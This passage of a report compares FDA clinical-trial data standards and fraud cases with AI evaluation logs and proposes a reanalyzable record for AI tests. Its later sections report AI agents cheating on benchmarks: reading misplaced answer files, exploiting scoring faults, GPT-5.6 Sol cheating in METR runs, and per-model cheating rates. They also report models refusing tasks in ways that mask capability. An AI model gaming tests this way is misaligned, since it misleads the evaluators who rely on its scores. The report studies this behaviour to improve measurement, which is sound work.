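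After the inspections, FDA found similar patterns in seventeen more studies that sponsors had already submitted, six from Synchron and eleven from Panexcell. Synchron argued that the pattern must be normal because it had appeared in several of its studies. FDA had seen no such pattern when other companies tested some of the same drugs, and took the argument as further evidence of a systemic problem. Panexcell removed the volunteers with suspicious data and showed that its results still passed. FDA replied that this gave it no reason to trust the remaining data.

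In September 2021, FDA rejected all data from both companies. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021) told sponsors to repeat any studies essential for approval. FDA also downgraded approved generics that relied on the data, so that pharmacists would no longer be advised to substitute them automatically for the brand. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* reported that more than 100 applications were affected, and possibly 200. FDA had found no safety problems with the drugs at that point.

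This case is good evidence for collecting individual records, because Synchron's overall ratio of 1.04 looks ordinary. It is weaker evidence for SDTM, since FDA's letters do not give the format of the data. FDA had also approved some of the drugs before it noticed the problem, so it needed someone to look for the right pattern as well as the data.

FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) reports a later case, in which the agency found signs of falsification at another Indian company, Synapse Labs, while analyzing study data that sponsors had submitted. FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* lists two further cases, from 2016 and 2025. These are only the cases that FDA detected. Copied blood samples are fairly easy to detect because they make different people's results look too similar, while a few numbers changed by hand would be harder to detect.

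### Altered mouse records

In May 2019, FDA approved Zolgensma, a gene therapy for young children with spinal muscular atrophy, a severe muscle-wasting disease. The agency did not know that the application contained manipulated data. The drug's maker, AveXis, had tested the strength of early batches on mice with a similar disease. Without treatment, these mice die at about 15 days old. Staff wrote each mouse's date of death on a card attached to its cage, copied the date onto a data sheet and used the sheets to calculate how long the treated mice survived.

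| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2019 | AveXis managers learn of an employee's allegation that two senior executives altered mouse data or told others to |
| 24 May 2019 | FDA approves Zolgensma |
| 28 June 2019 | AveXis tells FDA about the manipulation |
| 24 July to 2 August 2019 | FDA inspects the laboratory |
| 31 March 2020 | FDA announces that it will take no regulatory action |

The executives denied the allegation, and AveXis fired them. To check the allegation, investigators compared the cage cards with the data sheets and hundreds of spreadsheets. AveXis (2019) estimated that the first phase of this work alone took more than 2,000 hours. The company may also have missed an earlier warning. In August 2018, its staff noticed errors in the survival records for another batch. Most were off by one day, but four were off by 2 to 19 days, and FDA inspectors found no evidence that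 anyone had looked into those four further.

According to FDA's *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*, the manipulated results were a small part of the application, and AveXis had used them to develop its manufacturing process. They did not change FDA's favorable view of the human trials. Brennan (2020) reported in *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action* that an FDA official wrote that the agency would still have approved Zolgensma, but later than its target date of 31 May.

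SDTM does not cover tests of this kind, so the standard did not fail here. But reanalysis has the same weakness here as with patient 202's guessed reading, because anyone who recalculated the mice's survival from altered dates would get the altered result. FDA learned of the manipulation only because an employee spoke up and the company eventually told the agency.

### What the formats leave open

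Even honest sponsors can follow the same standard and produce different numbers. A table of side effects often counts only "treatment-emergent" events, and FDA gives two definitions of that term. One includes every event after the first dose, while the other excludes events that begin more than a set number of days after the last dose. If patient 103 fainted six weeks after she stopped taking the pill, her fainting would count under the first definition and probably not under the second. FDA wants each sponsor to agree on a definition with the review division and put it in the protocol. A reviewer who combines two trials may still have to recount the events under a single definition.

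Standardized data can also lose details recorded in free text. Suppose patient 103 told the nurse that she had been skipping pills because they made her dizzy, and the nurse wrote this in the chart. The case report form might have room only for "Dizziness" and "Withdrew from trial". The sponsor could enter both correctly without recording the connection between them, which the statistician needs to judge the imputed reading of 134. Longer written accounts can preserve such details, but someone has to read them one at a time, as in FDA's reviews of antidepressants and suicide.

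Outcomes decided by a committee of experts, such as whether a patient really had a heart attack, are also hard to recheck. A reviewer can tally the committee's decisions but cannot judge the cases again without the test results and notes the experts saw. If the dataset contains only the final decision, the reviewer cannot tell whether the experts all agreed or voted two to one.

No standard for this adjudication data existed in December 2025, so FDA advised sponsors to discuss their approach with the review division and explain in the reviewer's guide where the data are. CDISC's draft domain would show how each expert judged a case, but not the scans and notes on which the judgment was based.

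A standard format also cannot recover information that nobody collected. If BP01's protocol did not require clinics to count leftover pills, no dataset will show how many pills patient 103 took. A reviewer can see that she missed her week 8 reading because the dataset has a row marked NOT DONE, but no row marks a measurement that nobody planned.

### What the work costs

Much of the work of standardizing data is the same for a small trial as for a large one. BP01 has eight patients, but its sponsor still needs two sets of datasets, two define files, two reviewer's guides, an annotated form and the programs. The sponsor also needs staff who know SDTM, ADaM and MedDRA, or a contractor who does. A trial with 800 patients would have many more rows of data but a similar list of documents, so the cost per patient is probably much higher for small sponsors.

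Corrections add to the work. To remove the stray zero from patient 103's identifier, the sponsor has to replace the adverse event dataset. FDA also wants a new define file and a new study data reviewer's guide, each covering all the tabulated datasets. The sponsor's staff have to keep up with FDA's 92-page conformance guide, which FDA plans to update every March and October, and fit everything into the XPORT format, even if their own software doesn't have that format's limits.

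University researchers who run a trial under a noncommercial IND do not have to standardize their data. But if a company later wants to use the trial in an NDA, someone must convert the data, possibly years after the people who collected them have left, and may be unable to trace the converted data back to the original records.

The usual reply is that standards are much cheaper if the sponsor plans for them before collecting data. The 2006 estimate of about $9 million in savings assumed such early planning, but it came partly from CDISC itself and does not show what a small company would have to spend.

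FDA has good reason to ask sponsors for a standardization plan early in a drug's development. For human trials that will go to CBER, it wants a list of the planned domains and variables by the meeting that follows mid-stage trials. If BP01's sponsor designs its forms around SDTM, its programmers can set up the conversion once, while the clinics can still answer questions. The sponsor might also notice that the form has no place to record why a patient stopped taking the pill. Planning cannot help with finished trials, and a university team may not know that a company will one day want its data.

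### What outsiders can check

Independent researchers usually cannot repeat FDA's work because the agency keeps the submitted data confidential. Companies protect their other records too. When AveXis sent FDA its account of the mouse data, it cited the Trade Secrets Act and other laws against disclosure, and asked for a chance to object if anyone requested a copy. Patients' privacy is another reason for caution. A neighbor might recognize patient 103 from her age, sex, clinic and visit dates, even without her name.

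The FDA publishes many of its reviews, so an outsider might learn that its statisticians calculated -8, -6.3 and -4 for BP01. But without the data, the outsider could not check those figures or try a different assumption. Some sponsors share trial data with researchers on request, though they generally set the conditions.

The public knows about Synchron and Panexcell because FDA released its letters to them, with the drug names and study numbers blacked out. Fierce Biotech's *FDA asks pharmas to repeat studies done at two Indian CROs* pointed out that the names of the affected drug companies are missing too. Before the release, a researcher who saw only Synchron's overall ratio of 1.04 could not have split the 72 volunteers into two groups and found that both had failed.

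## The records AI evaluations produce today

Outsiders usually cannot recheck a drug trial because they cannot get the patient-level data. AI testing software produces the equivalent data almost automatically by recording each question and answer. But developers often publish only an average score, and the records behind it come in dozens of incompatible formats.

### From tasks to a score

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks that different testers can give to different models. For example, an invented benchmark called FIX4 has four tasks, each of which gives the model a computer program with a bug to repair.

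The tester runs the benchmark with a harness, software that presents the tasks, records the model's responses and scores them. More than two dozen harnesses exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. In FIX4, the harness sends the model its instructions. The model cannot open a file by itself, so it writes a request to use a tool, such as one that reads a file or runs a program. The harness carries out the request in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits a repair or reaches a limit. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent, and the software that connects it to its tools a scaffold.

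A run is one attempt at one task. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making programs faster, uses "run" in the same way and calls the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and outputs a "trajectory". Other researchers call this record a "transcript". After each run, a scorer marks the result. FIX4's scorer is a program that tests the repaired code and gives it 1 or 0. Other scorers compare an answer with a reference answer or ask a second AI model to grade it.

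Suppose the developer gives the model each task twice:

| Task | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 (out of time) |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

Five of the eight runs succeeded, so the aggregate score is 62.5 percent. If the developer leaves out the run that timed out, the score is 71.4 percent. If a task counts as solved when either run succeeds, it is 75 percent. A developer could defend any of these, but someone who sees only "75 percent" cannot tell which rule produced it. Real benchmarks have this problem too. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that even with every task's output fixed, the rule for combining scores could determine how much one bad task mattered.

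### What an Inspect log contains

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes an open-source harness called Inspect. It writes an evaluation log each time someone uses it. Inspect's vocabulary is slightly different: the whole of FIX4 would be a "task", each bug a "sample" and each repetition an "epoch". These are the main fields, based on UK AISI's *Log Files* and its more detailed reference page, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*:

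| Field | What it would hold for FIX4 |
|---|---|
| `version`, `status` | The version of the log format, and whether the evaluation finished |
| `eval` | The benchmark, model, dataset, limits and software versions |
| `plan` | The steps the harness followed and the settings for generating text |
| `results` | The aggregate score of 62.5 percent and the number of runs completed |
| `stats` | Start and end times, and how much text the model read and wrote |
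| `error` | The error message, if a fault stopped the whole evaluation |
| `samples` | Eight records, one for each run |
| `reductions` | Each task's score after combining its two runs: 1, 0.5, 0 and 1 |
| `config_updates` | Settings that someone changed during the evaluation |
| `log_updates`, `invalidated` | Later edits to the log's labels, and whether anyone marked a run invalid |

Each record in `samples` has fields of its own. For the second run at task B, they would include:

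| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `id`, `epoch` | Task B, second attempt |
| `input`, `target` | The instructions and the expected result |
| `sandbox`, `files`, `setup` | The isolated environment, the files in it and the script that prepared it |
| `messages`, `events` | The conversation, and the events of the run, such as tool calls |
| `output`, `scores` | The model's output and the score of 0 |
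| `limit` | The time limit, as the reason the run stopped |
| `error`, `error_retries` | Blank here, but otherwise any faults that halted the run or made the harness retry it |
| `model_usage`, `total_time` | The amount of text processed and the length of the run |
| `model_fallbacks` | Any switch to a different model during the run |
| `invalidation` | Who marked the run invalid, when and why (blank here) |

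An outsider could calculate all three of FIX4's possible scores from these records. The `limit` field distinguishes a model that submitted a bad repair from one that ran out of time.

The `eval` field also records the commit, an identifier for the exact version of the test's code. A separate flag shows whether the tester's copy had changes not saved in that version. If it did, an outsider who downloads that version may not get the code the tester ran.

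By default, Inspect saves the raw requests to the model and its raw replies only for the first few calls and for any that fail. A tester can save them all, or can turn off the detailed record of each run.

Testers can also change a score afterward, for example to correct a scorer's mistake. Inspect's editing function keeps the original value and records who changed it and why. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists commands that exclude runs from a finished log's metrics or score them as empty attempts, which are the two ways of treating task B's second run. But UK AISI's guide also shows how to load a log, alter it and save it again, so the edit history is complete only if everyone uses the functions that record changes.

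Logs can reach several gigabytes. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* explains how to make them easier to analyze by turning a folder of logs into tables linked by an evaluation identifier. A separate command exports a run's settings to a file that someone else can use to repeat the test.

### HELM and lm-eval-harness

Two other common harnesses keep similar information in a different arrangement. HELM comes from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and lm-eval-harness from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe how each one stores its results:

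| | Inspect | HELM | lm-eval-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | One log file | A folder of four or five files | One results file |
| Settings | `eval` and `plan` | `run_spec.json` | `config` and `configs` |
| Item-level data | `samples` | `scenario_state.json` and `per_instance_stats.json` | A separate file, if the tester turned on sample logging |
| Limit on answer length | `max_tokens` | `max_tokens` | `max_gen_toks` |

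Item-level data are results kept separately for each task or question. All three harnesses can save them, but a program written to read one harness's files cannot read another's.

### One test name, two scores

Different harnesses can also give the same model different scores on the same benchmark. In 2023, scores of both 63.7 percent and 48.8 percent were circulating for LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a large set of multiple-choice questions.

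Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and ran a public leaderboard, tested several models with three versions of the MMLU code: the original, HELM's and lm-eval-harness's. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the test. The results differed enough to change the ranking of the models, Analytics India Magazine reported.

This can happen when harnesses read a model's answer in different ways. A harness can ask the model to write a letter from A to D and mark what it writes, or it can calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and take the most likely one as its answer. Suppose a model gives B the highest probability of the four letters but, when asked to write, begins with "The". If B is correct, the second method gives the model credit, while a strict version of the first does not.

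Later accounts agree that the 48.8 came from lm-eval-harness but disagree about the source of the 63.7. Batzner and colleagues attribute it to HELM, while Analytics India Magazine attributes it to the original MMLU code. In Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), HELM's developers retested the major models, giving each model the same five worked examples per subject and, except for Anthropic's Claude, the same prompts. They published every prompt and answer, so readers could check how each answer had been marked.

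### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever is an attempt to put results from all these sources into one format. It is not another harness. Contributors translate existing results into a common record, which has five blocks:

| Block | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, whether they also developed the model, and whether the result came from a test or from a publication |
| Model | The model's name and how the tester gained access to it |
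| Configuration | Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are |
| Results | The score, its scale, its uncertainty and whether higher is better |
| Item-level data | A link to an optional second file with the prompts, answers and scores |

The optional file can hold single answers, conversations or an agent's full tool calls. The main record can include the optional file's row count and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. A reader can use these to detect a missing row or a later change.

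Batzner and colleagues supply converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness, and volunteers have added others for public leaderboards. The converters save a lot of work but can introduce errors. If the lm-eval-harness converter finds no numeric score for an item, it enters 0 and marks the answer wrong. In an SDTM dataset, the result would be blank and marked NOT DONE.

Validation software then checks each contribution for required fields, correct data types and permitted values, and flags likely duplicates. It cannot check whether a score is right. Once the project accepts a record, nobody may overwrite it, so contributors correct an error by adding a new record that points to the old one. The two LLaMA scores can therefore both stay in the collection, each labeled with its harness.

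The project accepts partial records because a stricter rule would have kept out many existing results. This helped it grow quickly. By May 2026 it covered 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats, with about 230,000 results. The number of models is probably too high, because the list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and for two spellings of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

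Many of the records lack important details. More than 98 percent do not identify the service that ran the model. On average across the 31 formats, only 23 percent of records give the temperature. The project's summary tables do not give the share of records with item-level data, but it is probably small, because about 71 percent of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and a paper's results table normally contains only aggregate scores.

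### What the common format revealed

Where item-level data exist, the common format makes it easier to see why two results differ. Batzner and colleagues took published HELM results for three older models on 14 benchmarks, ran the same tests themselves and compared the scores item by item. They could match the items in 39 of the 42 model-benchmark pairs.

The other three all involved Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same product. The published and repeated tests each had 1,000 items with the same identifiers, but they had no questions in common. A software update had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample. Anyone who matched the results by identifier would have compared answers to different questions. The researchers noticed because Every Eval Ever also gives each item a code calculated from its content.

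Among the matched items, the largest disagreement was on a reasoning test. The published answers from one model, Pythia-6.9B, were blank and had scored zero. In the repeated test, the model gave answers, and some were correct. HELM's underlying files showed that the model had also written something the first time, but each answer began with a line break. The harness treated a line break as the end of the answer and discarded everything after it, so the zeros did not measure how well the model could reason.

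Other differences were harmless. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92 percent of the scores agreed for each model, which is unsurprising because the settings made the models' answers partly random.

A comparison of two evaluation programs found that they calculate perplexity differently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Both programs start from the same total prediction error, *L*, and calculate *e*^(*L*/*N*). One sets *N* to the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the other to the number of words. For the model Llama-2-7B, the first gives 5.47 and the second 8.79. A reader who saw both labeled "perplexity" might conclude that they came from different models.

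With agents, the scaffold can matter even more. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 percent with one scaffold and 42.2 percent with another. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better with the second scaffold, so a tester could not correct for the scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### OpenEval and the case for item-level release

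OpenEval is a collection of evaluation data organized around individual items. Its developers' paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), makes the case for the collection and argues that anyone who publishes an evaluation should release its item-level data whenever law and ethics allow. OpenEval has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* is larger and lists 92.1 million responses.

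The schema has four levels. OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* illustrates them with a conversation from a benchmark called WildBench:

| Level | What it records | WildBench example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The original question and its source | A user asks for answers to every question on a worksheet |
| Response | The exact input to the model, and its output | Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers |
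| Model | The model's name, instructions, settings and tools | Temperature 0, with no tools |
| Metric | The scoring method and any reference answers or judge | GPT-4o grades the answers with a checklist and gives 0.78 |

Separating the original question from the exact input matters because harnesses often add instructions or examples to the question. With the checklist and the judge's name, another tester could have a person or a different model grade the same answers again.

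OpenEval's developers used the data to check the quality of benchmark questions. For each question, they calculated the average score across models, which shows how easy the question is, and the correlation between models' scores on that question and their total scores on all the others. A good question has a clearly positive correlation, because strong models get it right more often than weak ones.

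In one study, 66 models from before November 2023 answered 567 MMLU questions. On 144 of the questions, the models averaged less than 20 percent, which is worse than guessing among four options, and the average correlation was about zero. Some of these questions may be hard, but others could have misleading wording or a wrong answer key.

MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, had a smaller share of questions with low correlations. But many of its questions were too easy for 72 models released after June 2024. The models averaged at least 80 percent on 373 of 1,000 questions, and every model got the same score on another 22, so those questions could not separate strong models from weak ones. These statistics depend on which models the researchers chose, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. But the results changed little when the researchers left out any one developer's models.

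A third analysis raised doubts about what a test measures. One part of bAbI, an older benchmark, is meant to test basic deduction with questions such as what animal Emily is afraid of. If it does, whether the answer is "wolf" or "sheep" should not affect which models get a question right. But when the researchers grouped questions by which models tended to get them right, one group contained 326 of the 332 "wolf" questions, and another contained all 240 "sheep" questions. Some models may have scored well partly because they tended to choose certain animals, which an average score could not have revealed.

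### Contamination and extra work

The main objection to releasing test items is contamination. If a developer trains a model on published questions, the model can remember the answers, and its score no longer shows how it would do on new questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers can more easily remove test questions from their training data if they have a list of them, and that item-level responses help outsiders investigate suspicious scores. Testers can also keep some questions secret, give access only to verified researchers, or publish the questions after a fixed delay, such as one round of testing.

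The first reply works only if developers want to remove the questions. The restrictions on release are more convincing because they do not rely on every developer behaving well. However, OpenEval concedes that nobody has yet shown how well such restrictions work in practice.

The other objection is that releasing the records creates work for benchmark authors and testers. But they have already paid for the expensive part, which is generating the answers, and shared converters would reduce the remaining work of converting, checking and uploading the files. This answers the objection for a single evaluation, but a permanent public collection also needs storage, maintenance and funding, as the developers acknowledge.

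The work may save money overall. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations in their collection would cost up to about $370,000, excluding the extra cost of tests on agents.

### Evaluation Cards

A complete record can still be hard for a non-specialist to interpret. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine Every Eval Ever's records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, then add four kinds of information about each result:

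- whether it includes the basic settings someone would need to repeat the test
- how fully the benchmark's documentation explains it
- who reported the score, and what known risks the benchmark carries
- whether other reports used different settings or got a different score

Each score also has a place in a hierarchy, from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric, so a reader who sees a model's score on "MATH" can find out which version and part of the test the score covers. Researchers can see the names of the missing settings, while policymakers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

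When Reuel and colleagues applied this system to about 102,000 results, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting. Every record of an agent test lacked the plan and limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside tester had reported results. The outside testers' records contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. These figures cover only what is in the collection, and some developers may have published their settings in documents that nobody had converted.

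Independent confirmation was also rare, since 98.2 percent of the pairs had a score from only one party. In 94 of 181 sets of results with scores from more than one organization, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold.

### What outsiders found in agents' logs

Settings and scores may not be enough to interpret an agent's result, because an agent can succeed or fail for reasons the benchmark's designers did not expect. Several groups have therefore read the logs, usually with help from AI models.

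*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks and collected 21,730 runs. The researchers used written criteria and software called Docent to search the logs for shortcuts and failures. The official code for one benchmark, TAU-bench, which tests agents on customer service, included a ready-made agent that learned from worked examples. The researchers found in the logs that some of these examples were test questions, so the agent's score did not show how well it would handle new requests. They discovered this after they had finished testing the agent, and they removed it from their analysis.

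Logs can also show that a low score has an unexpected cause. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), Wynne and Ududec of UK AISI checked 6,390 transcripts and found that one model had refused about 30 percent of its tasks. It had sent its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so a refusal could look like a failed attempt. If a model refused 30 percent of its tasks and solved 40 percent of the total, it solved about 57 percent of those it attempted. The lower figure may be the right measure of how useful the model is, but it would understate what the model could do if someone got around its refusals.

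*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that better benchmarks, which some researchers propose as the remedy, are not enough because nobody can anticipate everything an agent will do. TAU-bench supports this, since its own developers had supplied the faulty agent. A more serious worry is that the AI models that read the logs make mistakes too. The paper responds that looking for one specified behavior is much easier than carrying out a long task. That is plausible, but a label from an AI model still does not show how much a shortcut changed the score.

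*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) measures that change by comparing scores with and without the shortcut. On part of a science benchmark, agents had access to a source that contained the answers. When they did the same tasks without it, their score fell by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another case, a fault in the scoring software gave full marks to an empty submission. Across five such comparisons, the shortcuts raised scores by 0.447 to 1. The researchers examined cases where they already knew of a shortcut, so the figures do not show how inflated benchmark scores are on average.

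## A reanalyzable record for an AI evaluation

Existing log formats hold most of what an outsider would need to recompute an AI test score. But a tester can leave out important parts, and the formats often mix what happened in a run with what the tester decided about it later. FDA's system separates the two, and an AI evaluation could do the same. The design below is this report's own proposal.

### The layers

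| In a drug trial | In an AI evaluation | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Raw transcripts | Every prompt, reply, tool call and tool result, unedited |
| Tabulated data (SDTM) | A runs table and an events table | What happened, without judgments about it |
| Analysis data (ADaM) | A scored table | Each run's outcome and score, with flags for the analyses that include it |
| Define file | A metadata file | The meaning, origin and permitted values of every column |
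| Programs | Scoring and analysis code | The steps from transcripts to scores, and from scores to the reported figure |
| Reviewer's guide | Reviewer's guide | Anything unusual, and the reasons for it |

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help criminals break into computer networks. It uses NET10, a test invented for this example, which has ten simulated networks that each contain a secret string of characters. The model attacks each network four times, for a total of 40 runs, and a run succeeds if the model submits the right string.

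The runs table has one row for every planned run, even if it crashed or never started, just as a good SDTM dataset has a row for a missed visit. These are the four attempts at the fifth network:

| RUNID | TASK | ATTEMPT | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| N05-1 | 5 | 1 | The model submitted an answer |
| N05-2 | 5 | 2 | The sandbox lost its connection |
| N05-3 | 5 | 3 | The model sent a message and stopped |
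| N05-4 | 5 | 4 | The model submitted an answer |

The events table has a numbered row for each message, tool call and error. Event 31 of run N05-1 is a tool call in which the model opened a configuration file that the developer had left in the test environment by mistake. The file contained the secret string. In late 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported a real case, in which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered that agents had found a solution in a configuration file on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

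Someone has to read the message in run N05-3 to decide whether the model refused the task. That judgment goes in the scored table:

| RUNID | OUTCOME | AVAL | DTYPE | SHORTFL | SHORTEV | AVALR | COMPFL | ATTFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N05-1 | Success | 1 | | Y | 31 | 0 | Y | Y |
| N05-2 | Crash | 0 | CRASH | N | | 0 | N | N |
| N05-3 | Refusal | 0 | | N | | 0 | Y | N |
| N05-4 | Success | 1 | | N | | 1 | Y | Y |

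AVAL is the score the developer used. In run N05-2, the sandbox failed before the model could submit anything, so there was nothing to score. The developer chose to count crashes as failures, so AVAL is 0, and DTYPE marks that 0 as imputed, like the LOCF in patient 103's week 8 row. SHORTFL marks runs in which the model took an unintended shortcut, SHORTEV gives the event to look at, and AVALR is the score after review. NIST similarly had its own AI reviewers return message numbers so that people could check their findings quickly. COMPFL marks runs that finished without a crash, and ATTFL marks runs in which the model really attempted the task.

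The metadata file would define AVALR as "AVAL, or 0 if SHORTFL is Y" and specify what counts as a shortcut. It would also record facts that apply to all 40 runs, such as the model version. As with ADVS, the developer should supply both the code that builds the scored table and the code that averages its scores. The developer would explain in the reviewer's guide why the sandbox crashed and list any departures from the original plan.

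### The minimum fields

An outsider would need at least these fields:

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Run identifier, task version and attempt number | To find missing or repeated runs, and to see whether the successes come from a few tasks |
| Exact model version, and the service that ran it | One product name can cover several models |
| Safeguards | Filters and trained refusals can hide what a model is able to do |
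| Prompts as sent | A harness may add instructions, and small changes in wording can change the result |
| Tools and internet access | They determine what the model can do, including whether it can look up the answer |
| Sampling settings | They affect how much the model's answers vary between attempts |
| Token and time limits | A model that ran out of time might have succeeded with more |
| Errors, with their causes | A broken sandbox says nothing about ability, but sometimes the model broke it |
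| Refusals | A model that will not do something may still be able to |
| Scorer version | A new scorer or AI judge may mark the same answer differently |
| Human overrides | An outsider needs the old score, the new one, and who changed it and why |
| Excluded runs, with reasons | An outsider may want to put them back |

Several of these fields have already mattered in practice. Batzner and colleagues point out that the same model can give different results when different services run it. NIST was running SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with internet access while other testers were running it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting, so NIST learned of the difference from transcripts the others had posted.

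In a controlled experiment on prompts, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. The cheating rate was 33 percent with the ordinary prompt and 8.5 percent with the strictest one, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more when told not to. A record that listed only "standard prompt" would omit one of the main influences on the result.

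### One test, four results

NET10's 40 runs end in 12 successes, 4 crashes, 6 refusals and 18 other failures, and the developer reports a score of 30 percent. From the scored table, an outsider can recompute this figure and try three alternatives in four lines of R:

```r
mean(scored$AVAL)                          # every run
mean(subset(scored, COMPFL == "Y")$AVAL)   # without crashes
mean(subset(scored, ATTFL == "Y")$AVAL)    # without crashes or refusals
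mean(subset(scored, ATTFL == "Y")$AVALR)   # and shortcuts count as failures
```

| Result | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 of 40 | How often did a planned run end in success? |
| 33.3% | 12 of 36 | How often did the model succeed when the equipment worked? |
| 40% | 12 of 30 | How often did it succeed when it tried? |
| 33.3% | 10 of 30 | How often did it succeed in the intended way when it tried? |

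The developer's 30 percent counts crashes of its own equipment as failures by the model. That makes it a poor guide to danger, since a criminal whose computer crashed would start again. Leaving out the four crashed runs assumes that they would have gone about as well as the others, which may be wrong if the model tends to crash the sandbox on hard tasks. The outsider can instead calculate the highest and lowest possible scores for the 40 runs, which are 40 percent if all four crashed runs would have succeeded and 30 percent if all would have failed.

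The 40 percent in the third row is more relevant to someone who fears that users will get around the model's refusals, but using it means assuming that the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. Testing a version without the safeguards would give a better answer. When the research organization METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and what METR (2026) calls a "railfree" version.

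In two of the 12 successes, the model took the secret string from a misplaced configuration file. Whether to count these is partly a matter of judgment. Real attackers look for passwords that people have carelessly left exposed, so finding one on the simulated network would be a fair success. But this file belonged to the test software and would not exist on a real network, so an outsider has good reason to score both runs as failures. Doing so makes the result 33.3 percent again. Two testers could therefore report the same number but disagree about how to treat the six refusals and two shortcuts.

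Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 35 percent. Only one of the four results reaches that threshold. If the developer can choose the calculation after seeing the results, it can choose whether the safeguards are required. It should therefore specify the calculation beforehand, as a drug sponsor does in its analysis plan.

None of the four results shows what would happen if someone let the model try repeatedly. The 12 successes could come from three networks that the model broke into every time, or be spread across all ten. The model would have broken into 30 percent of the networks at least once in the first case and 100 percent in the second. NIST's *New Report*, which announces a guide to statistical methods for AI testing, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance. An outsider who has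 the task and attempt numbers can calculate both the success rate per attempt and the share of networks broken into at least once.

METR had a much larger version of the shortcut problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would take) at which the model succeeds half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated:

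| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the interval became very wide.

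### How often agents take shortcuts

Some models cheat far more than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety test results that the company launched on 1 December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker gives the rates below for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the others:

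| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If these rates applied to NET10, a tester would expect about 25 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 40 runs to involve cheating, and most likely none of GPT-6.2 Astra's. But the rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios and are fairly uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A tester therefore can't correct a NET10 score by subtracting a model's usual cheating rate, and has to check the runs. Outsiders also can't fully recheck Gray Swan's rates, because the company keeps its test items private to prevent contamination. It pays for these public tests itself, Faisal reports, but also sells private evaluations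 to AI developers.

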